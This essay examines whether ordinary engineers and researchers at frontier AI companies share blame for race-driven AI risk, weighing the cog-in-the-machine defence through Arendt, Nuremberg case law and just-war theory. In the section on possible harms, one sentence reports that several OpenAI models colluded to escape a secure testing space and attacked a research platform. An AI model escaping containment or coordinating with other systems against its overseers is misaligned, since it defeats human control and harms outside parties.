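# The cog-in-the-machine defence and the responsibility of ordinary staff in AI companies

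## What is the cog-in-the-machine defence, and who in an AI company might use it?

The cog-in-the-machine defence, or cog defence, is the claim that a person is not to blame for a harm because they were a small, replaceable part of an organisation that other people directed. Defendants made it in the war-crimes trials after 1945, and employees still make it in ordinary company scandals. It is now relevant to frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, because many of their employees think that the technology could do enormous harm and that competition between the firms makes the harm more likely. If they are right, are only the executives to blame, or do the engineers and researchers who do the work share the blame?

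Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put that question before a very large audience. The 27-year-old researcher left the company, which makes the Claude models, on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage where a model absorbs vast quantities of data. Most of a model's raw ability comes from this stage. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

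According to TechSpot (2026), Coxon said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. His description of OpenAI's staff comes close to accusing them of not thinking, while he presents Anthropic's staff as having thought about the stakes and gone ahead. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he also asked researchers directly whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Two Anthropic colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he wrote but stayed at the company.

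A pretraining researcher is a good test of the cog defence. Many of the most prominent researchers who had left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety, according to a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, whereas Coxon helped build the abilities he now fears. A safety researcher can at least say that their work was meant to lower the danger. That is harder for someone in pretraining to say, because the warnings are about more capable models. But although Coxon worked closely on what might cause the harm, he did not set any company's strategy and was far from the decisions.

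Critics objected that Coxon had hardly been at Anthropic, though sources disagree about how long he was there. The headline on Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’: former Anthropic researcher quits in alarm* (2026) wrongly gives him three years at the company, while the article itself spreads the three years over both employers. Coxon's own figure, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), is four months, which means he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. But TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, which leaves ten weeks at most. The blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) repeats both the four months and the July start, which cannot both be right, and mentions critics who say six weeks.

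By any of these counts, he saw little of Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he worried about what racing would force people to do later. So the objection has some force against him as a witness to Anthropic's conduct, but much less against him as an example, because he did most of his pretraining work at OpenAI. There, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he worked on GPT-4o, one of the company's major models.

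### Arendt's cog-theory

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt gave the best-known analysis of the cog defence, and answer to it, after watching the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. In her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, republished by The Montréal Review in 2023, she used the term "cog-theory" for the view that people in a bureaucracy are parts of a mechanism.

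Arendt accepted much of the theory. Anyone who describes how a government works, with its offices and chains of command, has to treat officials as expendable: any one of them could leave and the system would carry on. All bureaucracies rest on that assumption. Political science then judges the system as good or bad by such things as the freedom or happiness of its citizens, and who held a particular post is a marginal matter. Within that inquiry, Arendt says, it is true that somebody else could and would have done the job, as the defendants often claimed.

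A court, by contrast, tries a person, and an official stands before it as a human being. If he answers that he was a mere cog, with no will or power of his own, and that anyone in his place would have done the same, the judges will rule the answer immaterial, because they want to know whether he committed the crime and why. If he says that the system did it, Arendt writes, the court asks why "did you become a cog or continue to be a cog under such circumstances?" If he blames his superiors, he has to name them, which makes them possible codefendants but leaves him on trial. Similarly, an AI researcher who says that the leaders are responsible for the race may be right about them, but he still hasn't accounted for his own conduct.

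Arendt still treated the system as a circumstance that can lighten the judgement of a person without excusing them, just as a court may take a thief's poor upbringing into account at sentencing. She also accepted complete powerlessness as a valid excuse for failing to stop the Nazis' crimes, but she did not extend it to people who took part. She was defending people who had withdrawn from public life under the Nazis and whom others then accused of shirking.

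Arendt's argument rests on her view that an adult who "obeys" is in fact supporting the enterprise, because no leader can accomplish anything without help. For her, the right question to ask such a person is "Why did you support?" Johannes Lang, writing for the Hannah Arendt Center in *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014), identifies a tension in this view that she never quite resolved. Arendt wanted to condemn the perpetrators as free agents but also to explain their actions by a human tendency to yield to authority, and the more convincing the explanation, the harsher the condemnation can look.

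### From past crimes to possible harms

Arendt was writing about mass murder that had already happened, and nothing Coxon describes resembles it. Arendt's essay is useful here for the structure of the argument, not as a comparison of people.

Coxon worries about race-driven risk, the danger that arises because competing companies develop AI faster, or with less care, than they would without rivals. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and leave everyone less safe. Each company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

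The worst outcome people fear is that humans lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and it may never happen. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control. Some smaller harms have already happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that in 2026 several OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure testing space and attacked Hugging Face, a research platform. Still, the daily work of building these models is lawful. No federal law in the United States regulated AI models when Coxon resigned.

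So a judge's first question, whether the defendant committed the crime, doesn't apply to most AI staff. But the charge of "gambling" is about risk. Someone who bets a neighbour's savings without asking does wrong when he places the bet, even if the bet wins. If imposing a serious risk on other people can be wrong in the same way, then we can ask who is to blame before a disaster happens, although the answer depends heavily on how large the risk is and what the person had reason to believe about it. Arendt's second question, why someone *continues* to be a cog, applies more easily, since it is fair to ask it of a researcher who can still decide otherwise.

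### Justification, excuse and mitigation

People who make the cog defence often switch between three different pleas. A justification is a reason that makes an act right in the circumstances. For example, a passer-by who smashes a car window to free a child from the heat has damaged someone's property but done nothing wrong. An excuse is a reason not to blame someone for a wrong act. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has an excuse. Mitigation, which is weaker than either, is a reason to blame or punish someone less without letting them off.

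Arendt uses an example from the writer Mary McCarthy to show why it matters to distinguish a legal excuse from a moral justification. A gunman tells you to kill your friend or he will kill you. Arendt says that fear for your life might excuse you in court, but it would not make the killing right.

Coxon attributes to Anthropic the argument that it must build the technology because others would do so less responsibly. This argument tries to justify the work. Arendt had heard something similar from German civil servants who said they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse, and she distrusted it because people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. Whatever its merits for an AI company, an employee who relies on this argument is not using the cog defence, because he is claiming credit for a decision rather than saying that someone else made it.

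"Responsibility" can mean three things here. People are causally responsible for an outcome if what they did helped to bring it about, morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise for it, and legally responsible if the law can punish them or make them pay damages for it. An engineer who speeds up the software that feeds data into a training run has some causal responsibility for whatever the finished model does. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she knew and what choices she had. She may well have no legal responsibility. An employer, by contrast, may owe damages for a delivery driver's crash without having done anything blameworthy.

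Arendt adds political responsibility, which a government takes on for the deeds of its predecessors and a nation for its past. People can bear this responsibility without being guilty. She held that only individuals can be guilty, and she thought that Germans who confessed to collective guilt had ended up shielding the actual culprits, since "where all are guilty, no one is". Her remark also applies to anyone who says that the whole AI industry is to blame without identifying who in it is.

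### Six claims in one

The imaginary defendant in Arendt's essay runs several claims together in a single breath. Taken apart, and with a few that he leaves out, the cog defence contains at least these:

1. *I was told to.* The employee carried out an instruction, so the blame belongs to whoever gave it. The military version is the plea of superior orders, which the Nuremberg tribunal refused to accept as a full defence.
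2. *It was my job.* This is more ambitious, because it says that the role made the act permissible, much as a barrister's role permits her to argue for a client she thinks guilty. If it succeeds, it is a justification. Philosophers call the view behind it role morality.
3. *Someone else would have done it.* Here the employee points to their own replaceability and says that they made no difference to the outcome. Coxon's phrase "it's happening anyway" expresses the same thought about the technology as a whole.
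4. *I did not know.* Ignorance can be a complete excuse, provided that the person did not arrange to stay ignorant.
5. *I could not leave.* This too is an excuse, and its strength depends on what leaving would have cost. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, though he still held equity in OpenAI.
6. *Anyone would have gone along.* The appeal is to social pressure. When Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote of an organisation where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", in a letter that Gizmodo quotes. Pressure of this sort usually looks like mitigation at best, since a failing can be very common and still be a failing.

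The claims are hard to reconcile. A person who says both "I did not know" and "I could not leave" needs to explain how both are true, because someone who felt trapped had presumably noticed a problem with the work. Saying "I could not leave" also suggests that the work was unacceptable, which conflicts with what "It was my job" implies. The claims need different evidence too. Payslips and contracts can help show whether someone could leave, but not whether a replacement would have done the same work.

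### Who does what in a frontier AI company

The strength of each of these claims depends on who makes it. Companies differ in structure, but they divide work in broadly similar ways.

The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and oversees the largest decisions. The chief executive and other executives decide how much to spend on computing power, when to train a new model and when to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumed under tighter controls. A pretraining researcher could have argued for halting or resuming the training but didn't have the authority to order either.

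Everyone below that level is rank and file in the sense used here, meaning an employee who does not set company strategy. Research team leads are among the most senior of these employees. One is Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. Team leads typically choose experiments, have a say in hiring and can get executives to listen to them. The researchers and engineers rank below them. Some work on pretraining, as Coxon did. Others train the pretrained model further to follow instructions, test it for dangerous abilities, build safeguards against misuse, keep the thousands of chips running, or turn the model into something customers can use.

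The work of safety staff may reduce the danger, but it may also be what allows a company to release its next model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that this work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake.

Support staff include recruiters, lawyers, accountants, salespeople and the people who run the offices. They are the most likely to seem like cogs, and the description is hard to dispute for an office cook. But how closely someone works on the model is a poor guide to how much influence they have. A recruiter who brings in fifty pretraining researchers may do more to speed up the race than any one of those researchers, and salespeople bring in money for the next training run.

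Executives can use the cog defence too. Arendt wrote that one man made the decisions in the Third Reich, and that Hitler was right to call himself the only irreplaceable person in Germany. Nobody in the AI race is in that position, so the head of any one company can say that the others would carry on if it stopped. Anthropic argued this in February when it dropped its pledge.

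## What do people in the AI field say about blaming ordinary staff?

People who worry about AI risk were arguing about AI companies' staff well before Coxon resigned. Much of the argument has been among effective altruists (EAs), whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them work at OpenAI or Anthropic or have friends there. In *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Eevee (2023) asked the movement to stop judging people for where they work, after overhearing someone at a party tease a friend for "selling out" to an AI organisation. Most people who replied disagreed, and some critics have since gone much further.

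### Should people shame those who join?

Carlsmith (2025) announced his new job in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of more powerful AI, responded publicly with one word, "Sellout". According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, the interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith until he read it. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira asked on his show whether people should publicly shame individuals who take such jobs, and Elmore criticised several respected figures in AI safety by name.

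Many people join an AI company hoping to make it more careful. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, argues that one new employee cannot change a company of a thousand people that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she writes. The employee gets "frogboiled", or changed too gradually to notice. In 2016 she favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks that everything changed around the time of ChatGPT, when the product became extremely valuable and companies were clearly racing each other.

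Elmore doesn't think that safety staff do much direct damage. A commenter called Jason asked her what would happen if all the effective altruists at these companies quit and less careful people took their places. She said that almost nothing would change at the companies. Her main complaint is that the jobs keep people quiet, which implies that safety researchers are to blame more for their silence than for their work. People sign confidentiality agreements, hope for a job at a lab, or defer to friends who work at one, so the public never hears the warnings they could have given.

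If Elmore is right that staff gradually stop seeing the danger in their work, blame becomes harder to place. An engineer who sincerely sees little danger in her work after five years may seem to have an excuse. But if she knew at the start that the job would probably change her mind, she is partly to blame for deciding to join, just as a driver too drunk to judge his own state is to blame for starting to drink with his car keys in his pocket. By this argument, people who joined recently and had heard the warning are more to blame than someone who joined in 2016, when Elmore would have approved.

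Elmore offers little evidence that the change is inevitable. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that her claim did not match his impression of people at the companies, and that working there can give someone the knowledge and standing to speak about the dangers. Jason's more modest version is easier to believe. He said that people underestimate how much money and prestige sway them and overestimate how much they sway others. He suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone. He also suggested precautions, such as living well below one's salary, keeping friends outside the company and committing publicly to the conditions that would make one quit. An employee who has taken none of these has less reason to trust her feeling that the work is fine.

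Some critics want society to stigmatise everyone who works in the AI industry, as well as trying to persuade them to leave. They observe that people direct moral anger at other people, not at arms races or market failures. In their view, someone who says the industry is gambling with every child's life but stays on good terms with the engineers doing it will seem not to believe it. They also regard ostracism as an old and effective way to enforce shared rules, and would accept back anyone who left and told the public what they had seen. They think high pay makes employees more blameworthy, because it suggests that staff understood the danger and took the money anyway.

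This view treats blame partly as a way to change what people do, and blame can fail at that even when the person deserves it. Some employees reply that being called evil only makes them less willing to listen. Jason's point about replacements also applies, since stigma will weigh most on staff who already have doubts and least on those who have none. Habryka, one of the sharpest critics to answer Eevee, wanted social consequences without the insults. He said that he would respect people less for working on capabilities (making the models more powerful), and that without a very good reason they should not remain members in good standing of the movement. But he thought critics should tell them so honestly in conversation, without bullying them with an implied consensus.

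### Negligent, reckless or evil?

Some people, including some company staff, take the milder view that many employees are negligent or wilfully ignorant but not evil. Most of these employees have heard the arguments about catastrophe at least once, often from their own chief executives, and have not thought them through. People who hold this view call that a real but very ordinary moral failing. They don't think a job title shows that someone intends the harm critics expect from the job, and would instead condemn particular acts, such as breaking a promise or keeping quiet about a belief to win favour.

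The weakness of this defence is that an engineer's failing may be ordinary, but most people who shrug off an argument about AI risk are not building the models. We expect more care from someone who handles explosives than from someone who handles parcels, even if both are equally absent-minded. So the defence may show that she is no worse a person than her neighbours and still leave her with more to answer for.

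"Negligent" may also be too kind a word for some staff. Negligence usually means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, while recklessness means seeing the risk and taking it anyway. Søren Elverlin, another commenter on Eevee's post, described meeting an Anthropic developer at a party who worked on capabilities and put the probability of doom at 50 per cent. When Elverlin asked about safety, the man did not seem to have given it much thought. This is one person's memory of one conversation, which is too little to judge a workforce by. But if it is accurate, the developer could not plead ignorance, because he believed the risk was high and did the work anyway.

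A commenter called levin proposed a way for an outsider to tell a careless employee from one who has thought hard and reached a different conclusion. The outsider could politely tell the employee that their work seems harmful and listen to the answer, which should make sense if the employee is acting in good faith. levin added that the norm Eevee wanted would keep such people from learning that others think they are doing harm, which they need to know.

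### Does the role matter more than the employer?

Eevee soon edited the post to explain that the plea, which had seemed to cover AI staff in general, applied only to people who work on safety at the big AI companies. In the comments, Eevee agreed that it "seems morally wrong" for engineers with plenty of other options to choose capabilities research.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has worked out this position in the most detail. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024), which draws partly on surveys of people it regards as experts, it concludes that "it's complicated". It thinks some roles can reduce risk even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. These include safety research, some governance work, designing the rules for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. But it says the great majority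 of jobs, including marketing, recruitment, sales and operations as well as engineering, mainly speed up the arrival of more powerful AI. It advises people to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them succeed.

80,000 Hours also ranks technical work by how much it speeds up AI development. Its impression is that training ever larger models on more computing power and data contributes most, and that adapting a finished model to particular uses contributes less. By that ranking, Coxon's work on pretraining is among the hardest in the industry to defend.

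Sorting people by role is hard in practice because companies choose the job titles. Habryka warned that a company can label a job as safety work when its main result is more revenue. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. 80,000 Hours accepts that this method has helped people control models and arguably sped up the whole field, though it guesses that much research of this kind still lowers the risk on balance. So a safety researcher has to look at what her own project does rather than rely on her team's name.

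The review discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. That is a reason to read it with some care, although its advice to avoid most jobs at AI companies would not help those companies recruit. A more important limit is that 80,000 Hours assesses the effects of jobs, not the guilt of the people who take them. Someone can take a harmful job in honest error, though that is harder to claim after reading the review.

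80,000 Hours' more recent *What should you do next?* tells company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its three examples is a group of OpenAI employees whose objections to the company's political activities led it to make clarifications and commitments. The other two are people who used what they had learned at OpenAI after leaving, which fits Elmore's view of where influence lies at least as well as it fits 80,000 Hours' view.

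### Can it be right to join a company that may do great harm?

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he studied whether advanced AI might wipe out or disempower humanity. His explanation for joining is unusual because he concedes nearly everything a critic would say against him.

Carlsmith puts the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in that, and that everyone who chooses to work there "should face this fact directly". He doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. He describes the best available plan as hoping that controlling superintelligent systems takes no great scientific advance, or else having weaker AI systems make that advance for us, quickly and under commercial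 pressure, while we struggle to check their work. He says the medical and economic benefits do not justify such a risk at present. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he believes it probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. An AI company can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, set standards that others copy, and support regulation with some authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that they outweigh what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that the comparison is tricky because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

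But Carlsmith bases his decision on whether his own work at Anthropic would do good, not on that belief. He thinks it could, even if the company did harm overall. He knows people working on safety at institutions he considers much more harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there. He acknowledges that good results might not settle the matter, since some acts may be wrong whatever they achieve. His answer relies mainly on a strong intuition that people he knows, such as Evan Hubinger, are not doing wrong. An intuition about his acquaintances is rather weak evidence, particularly since he was about to join them.

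Carlsmith would treat losing the ability to do the public writing he wants as a strong reason to leave Anthropic, which has agreed that he can write freely on most subjects without its approval. He intends to manage his finances so that leaving is easy, and if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't say what events would lead him to either conclusion. Michael Dickens, the first commenter, asked him what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out. Someone whose views drift with those of his colleagues could keep postponing the decision if he hasn't fixed an answer in advance.

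Carlsmith is offering a justification, not a cog defence. Would the same justification work for an engineer who makes the models more powerful?

Carlsmith's argument covers a pretraining engineer much less well than a safety researcher. He accepts that a new employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. A safety researcher can reply that she pushes in a different direction from the company as a whole. A pretraining engineer usually can't, because training a stronger model is what the company is already doing. Her case therefore depends on the belief that Anthropic does more good than harm, which Carlsmith avoids relying on.

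Even that belief is not enough to justify an individual engineer's work. Carlsmith compares a world with Anthropic to one without it, but an engineer does not decide whether the company exists. Her work makes its next model a little stronger or gets it finished a little sooner. The world could be better off with Anthropic in it and still be worse off each time the company speeds up. She also has to believe that the company must stay near the front of the race to do its good work. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, because research on the strongest models and credible warnings about them both depend on having such models. The argument then depends on whether the company's leaders will act well when doing so is against their interests. Carlsmith is wary of counting on that, and three months after he published his post, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt.

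So a capabilities engineer can use the argument only if she has good reason to trust the company, and she cannot use it if she thinks the company does more harm than good. She might instead say that she is learning skills for later safety work. 80,000 Hours does not rule that out, but is wary of it because the same reasoning can excuse almost anything.

### Are critics blaming staff for the wrong harms?

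Everyone cited so far takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but other critics of the industry think the catastrophe story is part of the problem. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) writes that whatever the chief executives and their employees believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms. She notes that the executives' warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation could set off a panic, and describes Coxon and Hubinger as "mere foot soldiers".

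Scientific American's *Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists present harms of AI, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. The linguist Emily Bender adds environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

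Lennard and Ball mainly criticise executives and the industry's picture of itself, not engineers. An older argument applies more directly to staff. According to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, the researchers Dourish and Bell, writing about an earlier wave of technology, held that a focus on the future absolves technologists of responsibility for the present. An engineer who worries about extinction may feel that she is taking her responsibilities very seriously, yet never ask who is breathing the exhaust from the data centre's generators.

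Judging employees by present harms would also change who bears the most responsibility. The salesperson who sold the police an unreliable face-recognition system and the engineer who knew its error rate are much more closely connected to a wrongful arrest than a pretraining researcher is. Because these harms have already happened to identifiable people, asking who helped to cause them doesn't require estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

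But a warning can be true even if it is convenient for the person who gives it. Ball acknowledges that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google to speak more freely, also thinks the risk of extinction is significant. A company can harm people now and also endanger many more later, and an employee can share the blame for both.

### Where the views part

Elmore and Carlsmith disagree less about the danger than the word "sellout" suggests, since both think the companies are building something that could be disastrous and don't know how to make it safe. They disagree about whether an employee can push against the company's direction, and whether he would notice if he had stopped. It would help to know how often employees' objections have changed a company's decision, and how people's estimates of the risk shift after they join.

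Evidence would do less to settle the dispute between those who call AI staff evil and those who call them negligent, because two people could agree on every fact about an engineer's work and still disagree about how to judge the engineer. The first group looks at the size of the possible harm and at what condemnation might achieve, while the second looks at what the employee believed and how carefully she formed that belief.

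Hardly anyone in the debate says that the staff are cogs. Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours defend some jobs by arguing that the people in them can make a difference. Ball comes closest when he calls staff "foot soldiers", but he uses the phrase to question how much weight their warnings deserve, not to excuse them for what they built.

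## Does responsibility for the race belong only to those who decide?

Ball called AI staff "mere foot soldiers" to question how much weight their warnings deserve. The phrase also suggests a defence of them, because people don't usually blame foot soldiers for starting a war. On this view, the leaders are responsible for the race, and an engineer who does her own work honestly shares none of that responsibility.

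There is a serious argument that responsibility for the race belongs only to those who decide. A company races by deciding how long to test its models and whether to wait for its rivals, and no engineer makes those decisions. Suppose an engineer repairs the software that feeds data to the chips. She would make the same repair at a company that had agreed to slow down, and nobody would object. If her work is dangerous, it is only because of a policy other people chose. Those people also know more than she does about what rivals are doing. Only they can negotiate a joint slowdown with other companies, and if they stopped racing, her part in the race would end immediately.

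### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release. A group of staff first assesses the risks and recommends safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Above Altman is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns only 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

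Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, though the safety committee's chair does not. Formal power can also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026, has a more complicated structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects most of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Other employees receive special shares with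 votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. The staff as a group therefore have a small formal role in governing the company, but not in deciding what it trains.

The filing is less clear about who can stop a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to defer to the board on releasing one. Anthropic also states in the filing that the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

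Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is clearer about who decides. In the version that took effect in July, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. But if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, both must approve the risk report.

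That exception matters here because an engineer might say "It's happening anyway" about her own work, but the most senior people at Anthropic have reserved for themselves the decision to act on that claim. They also can't easily say that the race leaves them no choice, since Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

### Aggressive war as a leaders' crime

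The best legal parallel is in international law, whose judges and drafters have treated aggressive war as a crime that only leaders can commit. After the Second World War, the Allies prosecuted Germans for planning and waging such a war. Millions of people had fought in it or supplied it, so judges had to decide how far below the leadership the charge could extend.

In 1946 the main Nuremberg tribunal acquitted Albert Speer of waging aggressive war, even though he had run Germany's arms production. The judges held that his factories had aided the war as other businesses had, and that this did not amount to waging it. They convicted him of other crimes for his part in the use of forced labour.

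Two years later an American tribunal tried thirteen senior German officers, three of them field marshals, in the High Command case. The judges ruled that guilt for aggressive war depended on a man's "power to shape or influence the policy of his state", not on his rank. He also had to know that the war was aggressive. A man with both the knowledge and the power was guilty if he used his position to further the war, but not if he did what he could to hinder it. The judges acquitted all thirteen on this charge because they had carried out Hitler's policy without shaping it, but convicted eleven of them of other crimes.

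The International Criminal Court has a narrower rule. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, limits the crime of aggression to people "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military actions. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has criticised this wording as a retreat from Nuremberg because it excludes industrialists and others who can influence a policy without controlling it.

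The parallel with AI is close in one respect, because in both cases the policy makes the difference. A soldier who fires a rifle does the same thing in a war of defence as in a war of conquest, and the engineer makes the same repair whether or not her company is racing. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would plainly meet the Nuremberg test of influence, and Coxon would not. But a senior researcher whom executives consult before a training run might meet it, and the experts who draft Anthropic's risk reports might too if executives usually follow their advice. The judges would then ask whether these people had used their influence to speed the company up or slow it down.

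The tribunal that tried the managers of the chemical company IG Farben, also in 1948, gave a reason for drawing the line so high. If it convicted people who had followed rather than led, it could see no practical limit that would spare the private soldier, the farmer who grew more food for the army or the housewife who saved fat for munitions.

That is a good reason to limit criminal punishment, but a weaker reason to think that nobody lower down did anything wrong. In the High Command case, the judges drew the boundary between "criminal" and "excusable" participation. Calling participation excusable implies that there was something wrong to excuse, though the judges may have used the word loosely.

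### Managers who could have prevented the harm

American courts developed another rule about people with power in food and drug cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of the president of a drug company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments. The justices held, five to four, that the offence covered anyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction.

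The Court went further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park, who was fined $250, argued that he had left hygiene to subordinates he trusted. The Court ruled that a manager is liable if his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and he failed to do so, although he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless.

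Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It prevents leaders from using their own version of the cog defence, such as when the president of a huge company blames the people below him. Managers lower down can also be liable, because liability depends on whether they had the authority to put things right. A similar rule for AI might cover the manager who signs off a model's safety tests, but not an engineer who can only complain about them. For now this is just an analogy, because prosecutors can use the doctrine only when someone has broken a law, and training a more powerful model does not in itself break one.

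### Do soldiers answer for their war?

Philosophers disagree about whether the legal line is also the moral one. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), argues that soldiers answer for how they fight but not for whether their side should be fighting. On his view, a soldier who shoots prisoners commits a crime whichever side he is on, while one who fights by the rules commits none, even in a war of conquest, and is the moral equal of the enemy soldiers he faces. Walzer argues that states conscript soldiers or bring them up to see fighting as a duty, that soldiers know little about the war's causes, and that the soldiers on each side endanger those on the other. If the same division applied in an AI company, an engineer would be to blame for faking a safety test but not for the decision to race.

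In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan replies that soldiers do bear responsibility for the war they fight. He argues that a soldier defending his country against an unjust invasion keeps his right not to be killed, just as a bank guard keeps that right when he draws a gun on a robber. So a soldier who fights for an unjust cause kills people he has no right to kill, and he acts wrongly even if he carefully follows the rules of war.

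McMahan thinks many soldiers are much less to blame than their acts alone would suggest, and some may not be to blame at all, because governments threaten them, mislead them and recruit them young. But he also thinks people should take more care over their beliefs when more is at stake, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse for killing than for most other things.

McMahan doesn't want courts to punish ordinary soldiers for fighting in an unjust war. No state could give a whole army fair trials, and soldiers who expected punishment might be slower to surrender. One can therefore consistently accept the High Command rule as law and agree with McMahan about morality.

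An AI job resembles a soldier's in some ways. Engineers often work in secrecy on a small part of a plan, and their leaders may tell them that a more dangerous rival will win if they slow down. People at several companies can believe this at the same time, just as two armies can each believe they are defending themselves.

But most of Walzer's reasons don't apply to AI researchers. No state conscripts them or jails them for resigning, and many have heard about the danger from their own chief executives. A soldier can say that he owes obedience to a government that acts for its citizens, but nobody owes a company that kind of obedience. Soldiers also fight people who are trying to kill them, while the people an uncontrolled AI might harm have not threatened anyone at these companies.

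Walzer himself might not give an engineer the soldier's exemption. When he discusses the citizens of a democracy, he draws on the philosopher J. Glenn Gray, who held that the freer people are to act within their community, the more guilt they bear for what it does.

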